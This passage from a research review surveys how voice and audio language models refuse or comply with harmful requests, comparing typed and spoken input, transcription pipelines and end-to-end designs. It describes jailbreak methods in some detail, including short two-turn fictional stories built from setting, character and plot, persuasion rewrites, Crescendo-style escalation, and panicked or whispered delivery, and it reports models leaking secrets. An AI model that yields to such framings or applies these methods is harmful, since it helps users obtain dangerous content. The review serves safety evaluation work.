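| Phi-4-Multimodal | 12 | 15–26 | 16 | 4 |
| Voxtral | 14 | 24–28 | 18 | under 1 |

Across all eight models, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. The unsafe rate was higher than in English for every model and language except Gemini 3.1 Pro in Spanish. Open models accounted for most of the gap. The share of controversial answers rose less, from 10.3% to 13.0%. These answers were most common for stereotypes, where a model could agree that Germans are punctual without triggering a refusal.

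About three-quarters of the entries are typed requests with irrelevant audio, so the language gap isn't specifically a finding about speech. Savoldi and colleagues think developers probably have too little safety training material in languages other than English, which would weaken refusals whether people type or talk.

Among the open models, the share of controversial and unsafe answers was generally lowest with text alone, higher with text and irrelevant audio, and highest with speech. The main exception was Qwen3-Omni, for which only one kind of irrelevant audio raised the share. With spoken requests, the share ranged from 10% to 44% across all eight models.

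The first of these steps is a clean comparison because the typed words were identical. For Voxtral, adding silence or noise raised the share of controversial and unsafe answers by up to 20 percentage points. Yang and colleagues had found a similar effect in Qwen-Audio, where adding meaningless sound to typed questions shifted the attack success rate by up to 33 points. The sound moved the model's internal states far from those the same question produced without it. This is hard to explain unless the refusals were tied closely to text-only input.

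The second step is harder to interpret because the spoken version used different wording from the typed one and divided the request between a recording and a message. Either change could affect the answer. Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen2-Audio, which is also one of the RedVox models, show how much a typed message can add to a spoken question. RedVox's follow-ups were milder than a demand for detailed steps, so their effect may have been smaller, but the published results can't separate it from the effect of the voice.

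RedVox has no condition in which the volunteer speaks the entire request, as people normally do with a voice assistant. Savoldi and colleagues left it out because earlier work found that models understand purely spoken instructions less well, and they didn't want to fill the results with irrelevant answers. But those answers would have been informative about real products, as GPT-realtime-2 shows.

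GPT-realtime-2 looks like the safest model in the table, but 9.9% of its answers were safe only by accident, more than its unsafe and controversial answers combined. In German, about 16% were safe by accident. Without those answers, its unsafe rate is still only around 1% or 2%, so it does refuse reliably when it understands the request. The model may not always have misheard, since most entries contained typed requests and it could have responded to the silence or noise.

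### Models that refuse as well in speech

The best evidence that refusals can carry over to speech comes from tests that use the same words in text and speech. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests in English and Chinese on eight models or model variants. All the open models and GPT-4o's audio version refused more than 91% of plain harmful requests, and switching from text to speech made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of typed requests in English, the lowest rate, but 92.1% of clearly spoken ones.

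Chen and colleagues got a similar result with 100 harmful requests and five models, four of them open. They scored answers from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful, and the average was 0.04 for typed requests and 0.05 for spoken ones. However, the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase rose from 10% to 26%. The extra answers evidently weren't very harmful. Some may have been refusals in other words and others safe by accident, but the scoring doesn't count these separately.

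Qwen3-Omni is the most convincing evidence that refusals hold in speech, because three teams tested it independently. It scored 0.03 in text and 0.04 in speech in Chen and colleagues' test, and it refused more than 91% of plain requests in Wang and colleagues' test. In RedVox, it was the open model that audio affected least. By contrast, up to 44% of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers in RedVox were controversial or unsafe. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to speech than to text, while Qwen2 tended to give more toxic answers to text, although both differences were small.

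Documented safety training doesn't explain the contrast. In the survey of 38 releases, Phi-4-Multimodal is one of the few models whose developers describe safety training, while Qwen3-Omni's documentation reports none. A close match between how the model represents speech and text internally may explain it better. Qwen3-Omni is one of the newer models whose developers train the language model jointly on text and audio, and its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni, also scored about the same in speech and text. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' open models started as finished text models and learned to handle audio afterwards.

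InteractiveOmni, another of Chen and colleagues' models, is an exception to this explanation. Its speech and text states were far apart for written jailbreaks, with δ above 3, yet its scores for plain requests were close, at 0.07 in text and 0.09 in speech. The mismatch even seems to have protected it, since one set of jailbreaks scored 0.83 in text but only 0.35 in speech. A model may resist a spoken jailbreak simply because it doesn't understand it well.

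A model that treats plain requests the same in text and speech may still treat disguised ones differently. Chen and colleagues converted three kinds of written jailbreak to speech, and all three became weaker on average. One fell from 0.71 to 0.45, largely because it depended on code formatting that a voice can't reproduce. Wang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks reduced refusals more in text than in speech, where models more often gave a short refusal. But *Now You Hear Me* (2026), which tested requests embedded in stories, found that speech raised the success rate by about ten points for OpenAI's model, while Qwen2.5-Omni remained more vulnerable to text.

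In Gemini 3 Pro, one kind of refusal can carry over to speech while another doesn't. Wang and colleagues asked it to repeat, format, check or save secrets such as account numbers and the keys that programs use to log in to services. It leaked them in 24% of typed cases, 78% of clearly spoken ones and 81% when the voices and backgrounds varied. The open models leaked slightly less in speech than in text, but they already leaked 67% to 82% of the secrets in text, so they had few refusals to carry over. Mishearing doesn't seem to be the cause. When Wang and colleagues asked the related Gemini 3 Flash whether clear English recordings contained such secrets, it was right 98% of the time, but it still leaked 89% of them. Google may have trained its models on many spoken requests for harmful instructions and few spoken passwords, but that is a guess.

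## Is it safer to transcribe speech first?

A developer who doesn't trust a voice model to refuse can transcribe the speech and let a text model decide. OpenAI kept its older transcription pipeline, Standard Voice Mode, available when it released GPT-Live in July 2026. In tests that used the same language model in both designs, a pipeline refused far more often than a badly trained end-to-end model and about as often as a well-trained one. But the text model can't respond to anything the transcript leaves out, which is sometimes what makes a request dangerous.

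### What transcription protects against

A pipeline that transcribes speech first gives its text model every request as text, which avoids the mismatch that speech can cause inside an end-to-end model. Filters and system prompts written for text also work without changes.

A transcript also removes tone of voice. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) reports that 38 of 95 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio succeeded when spoken in a panicked tone, but only 4 did when the same words were spoken neutrally. If a speech recogniser gets the words right, a text model can't tell the two deliveries apart.

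The developer can also have the text model write the whole reply and check it before the synthesiser starts speaking. With an end-to-end model, the user may already have heard part of a harmful reply by the time a filter detects it. Software is also currently better at checking text than audio. Savoldi and colleagues gave their judge model transcripts of the spoken requests because judges that take in audio perform worse. However, the user has to wait for the text model to finish the whole reply. If the developer lets the synthesiser start after the first sentence, the check covers only what the text model has written so far.

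Some end-to-end models effectively transcribe speech internally. Billa translated the internal states of two open models into words and found a transcript of the speech emerging in them. The models also needed this text-like information to do their tasks. But an ordinary text filter can't read internal states, so the developer gets little of the safety benefit of transcribing first.

Pipelines also handled noise better in Billa's tests, which used harmless tasks. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, the stronger pipeline lost at most 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while end-to-end models lost up to 12.7.

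### The same language model in both designs

Few safety tests compare a pipeline with an end-to-end model built on the same language model. The most informative is *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which tested several voice assistants on the 520 AdvBench requests in synthetic speech, and also in typed text where the assistant allowed it. Its two pipelines used OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, followed by either Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o. LLaMA-Omni, an end-to-end model, contains the same Llama model and takes its audio encoder from Whisper, so it is an unusually close match for the Llama pipeline.

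| System | Refused when typed | Refused when spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with Llama 3.1 8B | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| LLaMA-Omni (Llama 3.1 8B) | 98.5% | 11.3% |
| DiVA (Llama 3 8B) | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Pipeline with GPT-4o | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not tested | 98.7% |

The Llama pipeline refused 510 of the spoken requests and LLaMA-Omni refused 59. LLaMA-Omni still refused almost all text requests, so its speech training hadn't removed its ability to refuse, but it seldom refused spoken ones. DiVA is also an end-to-end model with a Whisper encoder and a closely related Llama model, but it refused about as often as the Llama pipeline, so this drop in refusals isn't inevitable in end-to-end models. GPT-4o-Audio refused two more requests than the GPT-4o pipeline, a difference too small to be meaningful.

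These figures are based on counts of stock refusal phrases, so LLaMA-Omni didn't necessarily give 461 harmful answers. *JALMBench* used a judge model and a different set of requests, and found a smaller but still very large gap, with LLaMA-Omni giving harmful answers to 58.9% of spoken requests and 9.6% of typed ones.

*AHELM* (2025) repeated the GPT-4o comparison with spoken jailbreak attempts, allowing one try at each. Two versions of GPT-4o's audio model refused 97.8% and 99.4% of them. Three pipelines, which combined different speech recognisers with GPT-4o, refused between 97.8% and 98.9%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how closely GPT-4o's text and audio versions are related, so these systems are less closely matched than the Llama systems. The test also had little chance of revealing a difference, because every system refused nearly every attempt.

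Pipelines did better than end-to-end models in a harder test that lacked such matching. In *VoiceAgentBench*, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) asked voice assistants, in English and six Indian languages, to misuse software tools for purposes such as fraud and harassment. Every system was told to refuse harmful requests. In English, three pipelines refused 39% to 60% of the requests, and three end-to-end models refused 7% to 52%. In the Indian languages, the pipelines refused 38% to 47% and the end-to-end models 3% to 15%.

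Transcription may not explain this result, because the pipelines also contained different language models, two of them much larger than those in the end-to-end systems. The best end-to-end model, KimiAudio, came within about four percentage points of the smallest pipeline in English. It fell far behind in the Indian languages, where it also filled in the details of harmless commands much less accurately, so some of its failures to refuse may reflect poor understanding. Pipelines weren't reliably safe either. When Jain and colleagues removed the instruction to refuse, the refusal rates of the two larger pipelines fell to about a quarter of their previous level. A pipeline relies on the text model's safeguards, which may be weak.

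### Does the way a model encodes sound matter?

LLaMA-Omni and DiVA behaved so differently that something other than the end-to-end design must affect refusals. *JALMBench*, a 2026 ICLR paper, suggests that the way a model turns sound into numbers affects them.

All 12 models in the benchmark take in audio directly, so it compares end-to-end models only with one another, not with pipelines that transcribe speech first. Its 245,355 audio samples are versions of only 246 harmful requests. One attack method, which makes 600 randomly altered versions of each recording, accounts for 147,600 of the samples. Other samples vary the accent, which had little effect on the average success rate.

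The researchers tested eight attack methods. Four came from work on text models and use tricks such as role-play and persuasion, and the researchers converted these to speech. The other four were designed for audio models and include editing the recording, spelling out a harmful word in audio while typing the rest of the request, and repeatedly rewriting the request in response to the model's answers. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. In a human check of 180 answers, GPT-4o had wrongly flagged 1.7%.

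Requests with no attack succeeded 17.0% of the time when typed and 21.5% when spoken. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 21.8% for one kind of written jailbreak converted to speech to 96.2% for repeated rewriting. These figures don't rank the methods fairly, because the rewriting method got 30 rounds and some of the others got one try.

The *JALMBench* researchers divided the open models into two groups. Seven represent sound as continuous vectors, and three convert it into tokens drawn from a fixed list. Tokens enter the language model in much the same way as words do, and a developer can train the model on sequences that switch between the two. This could help the model to treat a spoken request like a typed one. The researchers compared three models closely, using plain requests:

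| Model | Encoding | Success rate, typed | Success rate, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | continuous vectors | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | continuous vectors | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| GLM-4-Voice | tokens | 18.7% | 19.5% |

Plots of the models' internal states fitted these results. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless spoken requests formed a single cluster, while in Qwen2-Audio they were separated. In GLM-4-Voice, which cuts sound into pieces of 0.08 seconds, the spoken and typed versions of requests overlapped. The researchers concluded that tokens, combined with training on mixed speech and text, are the most promising route to a robust model.

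Their own results support this conclusion only weakly. Qwen2-Audio uses continuous vectors, yet the gap between its typed and spoken rates was as small as GLM-4-Voice's, and it gave far fewer harmful answers. The published rates for spoken requests average 25.9% for the seven models with continuous vectors and 22.5% for the three with tokens, a small difference given that the first group ranges from 7.3% to 58.9%. The other two models with tokens, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave noticeably more harmful answers to text than to speech. The researchers attribute this to poor performance with audio, so those models' safety with speech was partly accidental.

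The case for tokens therefore rests mainly on GLM-4-Voice, for which the paper gives two different spoken success rates. Its discussion of encoding uses 19.5%, while its table of results by voice gives 26.4%. The lower figure is consistent with the overall average of 21.5%. If the higher figure is correct, GLM-4-Voice had a gap of nearly eight percentage points between text and speech, and it is no longer good evidence that tokens close the gap. Training seems more likely to matter most, since Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni both use continuous vectors but only one of them learned to refuse spoken requests.

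### What a transcript leaves out

A speech recogniser's mistakes carry over to the text model. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples in which Whisper misheard an important word in a noisy recording and the text model acted on the error. An end-to-end model could often recover the meaning from the audio, though in one case it replaced "rap" with "rock". In a harmful request, a transcription error could hide a dangerous word from a filter or lead to an answer that is safe by accident. It could also make a harmless request look harmful.

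End-to-end models also misrecognise speech. In *VoiceBench*, Chen and colleagues added mispronunciations to harmless requests, which lowered the quality of answers by 14% for the Llama pipeline and by 17% to 34% for the five end-to-end models. Recognition errors are a bigger problem for a pipeline in languages its recogniser handles badly. When Jain and colleagues replaced Whisper's transcripts with correct ones, their pipelines filled in the details of commands at least 24% more accurately in the Indian languages other than Hindi.

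Even a perfect transcript can leave out signs of risk. To study this, Wang and colleagues divided the 22 tasks in VoxSafeBench into two tiers. In the first, the words themselves are harmful or sensitive, as in the tests of plain requests and secrets described earlier. In the second, the words are harmless and only the sound signals a risk. For example, someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive off at once, or an adult asks about violent films while a child can be heard in the background.

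One of their examples is a child who asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. An adult needs to know to switch off the power and use a stable ladder. A child should hear that this is a job for a grown-up. If both say the same words and the recogniser makes no mistakes, the transcripts are identical, so for any possible answer

P(answer | adult's voice) = P(answer | transcript) = P(answer | child's voice)

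Better refusal training can't change this, because nothing in the text model's input distinguishes the two speakers. The developer could make the model answer everyone as if they were children, but it would then refuse requests from adults that it should answer.

An end-to-end model does receive the child's voice, but it often fails to act on it. In the second tier, models often answered as usual even when a system prompt said that the speaker's identity, delivery and surroundings might matter. Wang and colleagues ran several checks to find out why. They confirmed that each transcript was harmless on its own, repeated key tests with human recordings, and asked the models whether the speaker was a child or an adult. The most advanced models usually answered correctly. They also responded appropriately when the prompt stated in writing that the speaker was a child, but often failed to do so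 when only the voice indicated it.

This suggests improving pipelines by adding the missing information to the transcript. For example, a separate program could estimate whether the speaker is a child and add that as a label. In VoxSafeBench, strong text models generally responded well to such written labels, so a labelled pipeline might handle the light bulb example better than an end-to-end model does. But the developer would have to decide in advance which features of a voice to label, and the program would sometimes be wrong. It would also be guessing traits from voices, and VoxSafeBench counts a model as failing if it guesses some sensitive traits this way when asked.

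Speaker labels also help when several people are talking. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about three-person discussions, such as what a particular speaker had been sure of. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 4.8% of the questions correctly from a perfect transcript without speaker labels, 87.5% when each turn had an anonymous speaker label, and 73.3% from the audio. The 4.8% is low by design, because the team kept only questions that a text model couldn't answer from an unlabelled transcript. The labels were also perfect, which real software can't guarantee. Still, a labelled transcript can evidently be more useful to a model than the audio. This matters for safety because an assistant that confuses speakers could refuse one person's harmless request because of another's remark, or reveal one person's secret to someone else.

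Delay is a weaker objection to pipelines than it used to be, because real-time voice models can also be slow. In tests by Shih and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime took about six seconds to start answering. The full-duplex model PersonaPlex took 0.6 seconds on the questions about discussions, but answered only 3% of them correctly.

### GPT-Live's mixed design

GPT-Live combines the two approaches. It holds the conversation itself but passes web searches, careful reasoning and longer tasks to a separate model. At launch that model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it would switch to newer frontier models as it released them.

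When GPT-Live passes a question to another model, both models' safety training can apply to the answer. Suppose a crying user asks which of two painkillers is safer to take after drinking, and GPT-Live passes the question on. GPT-Live's own training governs how it responds to the crying, whether it asks the other model for help, and what it says while it waits. The comparison of the painkillers reflects the other model's training, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI's live checks cover the whole conversation.

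Passing difficult work to another model has a safety advantage, because the requests that need the most expertise are likely to reach the model with the most developed safeguards. OpenAI judged that neither version of GPT-Live could plausibly reach OpenAI's "High" risk level for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks without help from another model. But GPT-Live can produce sexual content and emotional manipulation itself, since these don't require expertise, and only its own training and the live checks can stop it.

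Much also depends on what GPT-Live passes to the other model, which neither the system card nor the launch announcement specifies. If it sends text, the other model works like the text model in a pipeline. A panicked voice can't affect it, but it also can't detect that a child is asking unless GPT-Live includes that in the text. If GPT-Live summarizes the request, it might leave out the detail that would have led to a refusal.

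OpenAI's published tests don't separate the two models' contributions, because GPT-Live could pass work to the other model during them. The tests may also miss some failures that depend on sound. For the test based on users' recordings, the system card describes transcribing the audio and then generating a response. If GPT-Live received only those transcripts, the test couldn't show how it responds to a child's voice or slurred speech.

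## How do role-play and persuasion work when spoken?

A user can rephrase a request that a voice assistant refuses. People who jailbreak text models have long done this by wrapping the request in role-play, a story or a persuasive argument. This technique relies on wording rather than the sound of the voice, so it could work on a transcription pipeline as well as on an end-to-end model. But many of the prompts written for text models fail when read aloud.

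### Why written jailbreaks are hard to speak

In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT's voice mode by playing synthetic speech to the app from a laptop about 10 centimetres from the phone. They used 30 forbidden questions, five each on illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and invasion of privacy. Two of the researchers labelled the replies by hand, according to whether they answered the question.

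The team combined each question with five written jailbreaks that had worked well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only 5 of the 150 combinations got an answer. The jailbreaks failed partly because they were long, averaging 422 words and taking 171 seconds to speak. The app could treat a pause between sentences as the end of the user's turn and reply before the forbidden question came. In one case it replied when it had received only an invitation to play a game.

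The app also seemed to recognise the jailbreaks. It usually gave the same short refusal even when the team replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one, such as the sum of 1 and 1. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreaks, which would mean the app often refused because of the jailbreak prompt rather than the question in it.

Length can weaken a spoken jailbreak even when the model receives a finished recording and can't reply too early. One written jailbreak in *JALMBench* puts examples of harmful questions and answers before the real question. Its spoken version succeeded 30.9% of the time with one example but only 10.6% with three. The recordings with three examples lasted five and a half minutes on average, often longer than the models could take in. Formatting is another obstacle, as with the code-based jailbreak described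 earlier, which became much weaker in speech.

### A short story in two turns

Shen and colleagues then wrote jailbreaks meant to be spoken, using three elements from guides to fiction writing: setting, character and plot. The setting is fictional, such as a game or a film script, and the speaker assures the assistant that nobody will do anything bad. The character is a part for the assistant to play. The plot is the forbidden question, reworded to fit the story. The speaker introduces the setting and character, then waits for the assistant to play along before supplying the plot. The stories averaged 25 words and took eight seconds to speak.

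The team tested three such stories, which together had a success rate of 77.8%. The same questions asked plainly, with no jailbreak, succeeded 23.3% of the time, so the stories raised the success rate a little more than threefold. The paper's headline result is a more than 20-fold rise, from 3.3% to 77.8%, because it compares the stories with written jailbreaks read aloud, which worked less often than plain questions.

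The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates. The team used only the first story to test the number of turns, the story elements and the language.

| What the app heard | Questions answered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 7 of 30 | 23.3% |
| Five written jailbreaks | 5 of 150 | 3.3% |
| Three stories, two turns each | 70 of 90 | 77.8% |
| First story, two turns | 22 of 30 | 73.3% |
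| First story, one turn | 18 of 30 | 60.0% |
| First story without the assurance | 16 of 30 | 53.3% |
| First story without the character | 14 of 30 | 46.7% |
| Plot alone | 9 of 30 | 30.0% |
| Plain question in Chinese | 9 of 30 | 30.0% |
| First story in Chinese | 22 of 30 | 73.3% |

The plot alone did barely better than the plain question, so most of the increase came from the fiction around the request rather than from rewording it. Two turns succeeded on only four more questions than one turn, which could easily be chance. The story worked as well in Chinese as in English, but Chinese has plenty of training data, so this doesn't show what would happen in a low-resource language.

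Shen and colleagues also tried other storytelling devices, such as describing the crime in the third person or claiming that the aim was to expose it. They give before-and-after success rates for only one device, asking a milder question on the same subject first. It raised the success rate for pornography from two of five questions (40%) to three of five (60%).

The team counted an answer as a success if it addressed the question, even if it would not have helped anyone do harm. Their example of a plan to rob a bank reads like the outline of a heist film, with a safecracker, a lookout and a getaway driver, and ends by reminding the user that bank robbery is illegal. The stories clearly got past many refusals, but 77.8% is probably too high an estimate of how often they produced something dangerous.

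### Which voice mode did they test?

The paper describes GPT-4o as an end-to-end model that can interpret tone and emotion directly. But when the team ran its tests in May 2024, OpenAI hadn't yet released that ability to the public. Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that the app still used the older transcription pipeline. On 16 May, OpenAI announced in the app that a new voice mode was coming soon.

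The Decoder's *Creative stories can jailbreak ChatGPT voice, study finds* therefore concluded that Shen and colleagues had probably tested the older voice mode. It added that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4o was writing the replies. One of the study's results fits a pipeline in which the text model sees only a transcript. When the team asked the plain questions in neutral, female and male voices, the success rate in each of the six categories was the same for all three, although 30 questions are too few to rule out small differences.

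The study is therefore good evidence that a person could tell a short story to a popular voice product and get it to answer questions it was supposed to refuse. It provides little evidence about models that take in sound directly. Shen and colleagues didn't type the same stories for comparison, so they couldn't measure whether speech added anything, though in a pipeline it could hardly have added much.

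Chen and colleagues, who developed the formula linking typed and spoken jailbreaks, later tried the same method on five end-to-end models, using different requests. On the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale described earlier, the stories averaged 0.24, compared with 0.05 for plain spoken requests. On a June 2025 version of GPT-4o's audio model, the stories scored only 0.06, against 0.04 for plain requests, so a method that had worked well on ChatGPT a year earlier now had almost no effect.

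OpenAI may have trained its later models to resist such stories, but the stricter scoring also matters. The smallest model in the test, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, never answered a story with a stock refusal, yet its answers scored only 0.36. Counting refusal phrases, the usual shortcut, would have given the method a 100% success rate on this model.

### Does a story gain anything from being spoken?

*Now You Hear Me* (January 2026) compares text and speech using DeepInception, a jailbreak first written for text models. It hides a harmful request inside several layers of story. The researchers typed the stories to three models, then played the same stories in a neutral synthetic voice. (They also tried several persuasive tones of voice, which the next section covers.) A judge model, GPT-4o, labelled the answers. The table gives the success rates for three sets of harmful requests.

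| Model | Requests | Typed story | Spoken story, neutral voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | AdvBench | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | JailbreakBench | 40% | 47% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | MaliciousInstruct | 43% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | AdvBench | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | JailbreakBench | 84% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MaliciousInstruct | 73% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AdvBench | 99% | 56% |
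| Qwen2.5-Omni | JailbreakBench | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MaliciousInstruct | 93% | 66% |

The story mattered far more than the speech. Without any story, only 1% of the JailbreakBench requests played in a neutral voice succeeded on GPT-4o Realtime, and 4% succeeded on Gemini. With the story, the rates were 47% and 88%.

Speech seems to have helped a little with GPT-4o Realtime and, on two of the three sets, with Gemini. But two smaller checks in the same paper showed no such benefit. When people recorded 20 of the stories in a plain voice, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 45%, compared with 50% for the typed versions, and the rate against Gemini was 60% for both. With a different speech synthesiser and 50 stories, the rate against GPT-4o was 44% in speech and 46% in text, and the rate against Gemini was 76% for both. These samples are too small to rule out a gain of a few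 points, but they don't suggest that simply reading a story aloud makes it much more effective.

Qwen2.5-Omni gave far fewer harmful answers in speech, but only 13% of its failures to give a harmful answer were refusals. In the rest, it stopped too early, repeated the same sentences, or did both. A more stable version of the model might finish those answers. The size of the drop is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 80% rather than 56% for the neutral voice on AdvBench.

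The paper's most prominent figure, a 98% success rate on Gemini, comes from an experiment in which a language model refined each request over 30 rounds and the researchers kept the most effective speaking style from each round. The abstract attributes this figure to the narrative format, which was tested in a different experiment. The same 30-round procedure with an ordinary synthetic voice reached 90%. Neither figure measures how often a person would succeed by telling Gemini one story.

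*JALMBench* tested DeepInception on more models, with one try per request. It also tested a template from DAN, a collection of more than 1,400 jailbreaks named after a well-known role-play persona. For the ten open models, speech roughly halved the average success rate, from 42% to 21% for DeepInception and from 39% to 20% for DAN. The two commercial models went the other way:

| Model | DeepInception, typed | DeepInception, spoken | DAN, typed | DAN, spoken |
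|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 2.0% | 24.8% | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.0% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 72.4% |

One possible explanation is that OpenAI and Google had trained their models to recognise well-known jailbreaks in text, and the models were worse at recognising them in speech. This would also fit what Shen and colleagues saw, because the app they tested first turned speech into text. Nobody has tested this directly. The typed results for GPT-4o-Audio also need some caution. Its interface required sound, so the researchers added a second of silence to each typed request, and silence alone changed some models' answers in the tests described earlier.

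In both *JALMBench* and *Now You Hear Me*, nested stories worked somewhat better on GPT-4o when spoken than when typed, but the success rates differed greatly between the studies. Typed stories succeeded 2% of the time in one and at least 40% in the other. The studies used different requests, model versions and instructions for the judge model, so neither rate reliably predicts how often nested stories would work on another version of GPT-4o.

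Feng and colleagues compared fiction with other ways of wording a spoken request. Across ten open models, plain requests succeeded 7.1% of the time. The rate rose to 16.5% when the request was hidden among harmless talk, 17.6% when an explicit jailbreak was read out, and 37.6% when the request was framed as fiction. The fictional version took about 12 seconds per request to write, synthesise, run and judge, while searching through 20 versions of the speaker's delivery took 75 seconds. Feng and colleagues gave the models only audio, so it's unclear from their results whether the stories would have worked better or worse in text.

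### Persuasion without a story

A speaker can also argue for a request without presenting it as fiction, for instance by claiming a good reason for it. The persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) method rewrites harmful requests using persuasion techniques from social science research. The resulting prompts are ordinary prose with no special formatting, so they should be easier to speak than many other written jailbreaks.

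*JALMBench* used GPT-4 to write 40 persuasive versions of each request and counted an attack as successful if any version worked. The average success rate was 86.3% in text and 90.4% in speech, and it was higher in speech for 11 of the 12 models. But with 40 tries, success rates were high in both forms, which leaves little room to measure what speech adds. An attack needed 12.7 tries on average, so a person attempting this aloud would need patience and many prepared arguments.

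Chen and colleagues found that persuasion was less effective in speech than in text, with the average score falling from 0.82 to 0.70. Most of this drop came from InteractiveOmni, which, as noted earlier, resisted spoken jailbreaks much better than typed ones. The other four models averaged 0.82 in text and 0.78 in speech, and GPT-4o's audio model scored 0.75 in text and 0.74 in speech. Persuasion seems to work nearly as well in speech as in text on most of these models.

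An attacker may have only a microphone, with no way to refine a request by typing to the target. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues collected persuasive requests that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni, then played them to the four other models. The requests averaged 0.71 across those models and 0.81 on GPT-4o's audio model. The short stories from Shen and colleagues averaged 0.27 on the same four models. The comparison favours persuasion, because the team kept only the persuasive requests that had scored well on Qwen3-Omni but didn't filter the stories. Still, the results show that an attacker could develop an argument on a freely available model and then say it to a commercial one.

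### Conversations over many turns

Most of these tests judge a single answer, but a person talking to an assistant can reply to that answer. *JALMBench* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash and SALMONN, an open model, often agreed to help with a harmful request and then said nothing more. The test would count such an answer as a failed attempt, but a real user could ask the model to go on.

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of up to ten turns on six models, using 200 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the attacker. One method, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and gradually makes them more harmful, trying another angle after a refusal. Another, Violent Durian, applies pressure from the start by claiming authority or urgency. For comparison, *MUSE* also tested PAIR, which rewrites the request after each failure but sends it to the model without the earlier conversation.

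When the attacker typed everything, plain requests got a fully harmful answer 3% of the time, Violent Durian 27% and Crescendo 28%. Crescendo got a partly harmful answer, incomplete but still usable, in another 44% of cases. PAIR got fully harmful answers 75% of the time, so continuing one conversation wasn't the most effective way to use ten attempts. PAIR's advantage may be smaller on a voice assistant, where the attacker would have to start a new conversation for every attempt.

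The team repeated Crescendo and Violent Durian while switching each turn between text, audio, images and video, as far as the model allowed. On the four models that accepted audio, Crescendo's average rate of fully harmful answers fell from 33% to 28% with switching. Across all six models, none of the comparisons showed a reliable benefit from switching. Moving part of an escalating conversation into speech therefore doesn't seem to make it more effective, but the team didn't test conversations held entirely in speech, which might turn out differently.

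*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tests ordinary conversational ability by giving recent models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same conversation in four forms. The user's earlier turns are either audio or transcripts, and so is the latest turn. Applied to escalating harmful conversations, this design could show whether speech matters because the model loses track of what the user said earlier or because it responds differently to the final request.

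The survey by Feng and colleagues describes two studies that used audio conversations. In one, an attacker inserted harmful instructions partway through an otherwise harmless conversation and could get past the model's initial filters. In the other, prolonged gaslighting wore down a model's refusals. The gaslighting matches the persistent attempts in OpenAI's recordings from its older voice mode.

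In *MUSE*, the attacker's skill mattered much more than the medium. When DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the attacker on 50 of the requests, Crescendo's rate of fully harmful answers rose from 25% to 69%. Both attackers used the same method on the same models, so the same attack can look weak or strong depending on which model carries it out. These rates are rough. In a sample with many borderline answers, human reviewers agreed with only 58% of the judge model's "fully harmful" labels. But the judge model rated each reply separately, so it could also miss a harmful plan collected in harmless-looking pieces over several turns.

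## Can tone, speed or background noise change the answer?

A speaker can also change how a request sounds without changing its words. Most safety tests can't detect whether this works, because they use one calm synthetic voice. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* uses a single neutral American voice to keep accent and emotion from affecting its results. Tests that vary the sound have produced conflicting results. Delivery and noise matter a great deal for some older open models and much less for GPT-4o. The most striking result, for panicked speech, comes from a model that two other teams found almost unaffected by emotion.

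### Panic, anger and a whisper

Qian and Li took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and had Microsoft's speech synthesiser read each one in six ways. They evened out the loudness and dropped five requests, three of them because a recording's transcript didn't match the text closely enough. They played each recording of the other 95 to Qwen2-Audio once. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it and it contained a substantial amount of harmful text.

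| Delivery | Main change in the sound | Harmful answers, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | none | 4 |
| Panic | higher and far more varied pitch | 38 |
| Anger | more varied pitch, somewhat faster | 35 |
| Fast | much faster | 32 |
| Commanding | lower pitch, a different speaker | 29 |
| Whisper | little pitch variation, slower | 28 |
| Any of the six | | 44 |

Every unusual delivery got at least seven times as many harmful answers as the neutral one. Panic and whispering change speed and pitch variation in opposite directions, yet both worked, so neither feature alone explains the results. Qian and Li can't separate the features' effects further because each delivery changed several features at once. The commanding delivery also used a male voice because the female voice used for the others couldn't go low enough. The other five deliveries covered 40 requests.

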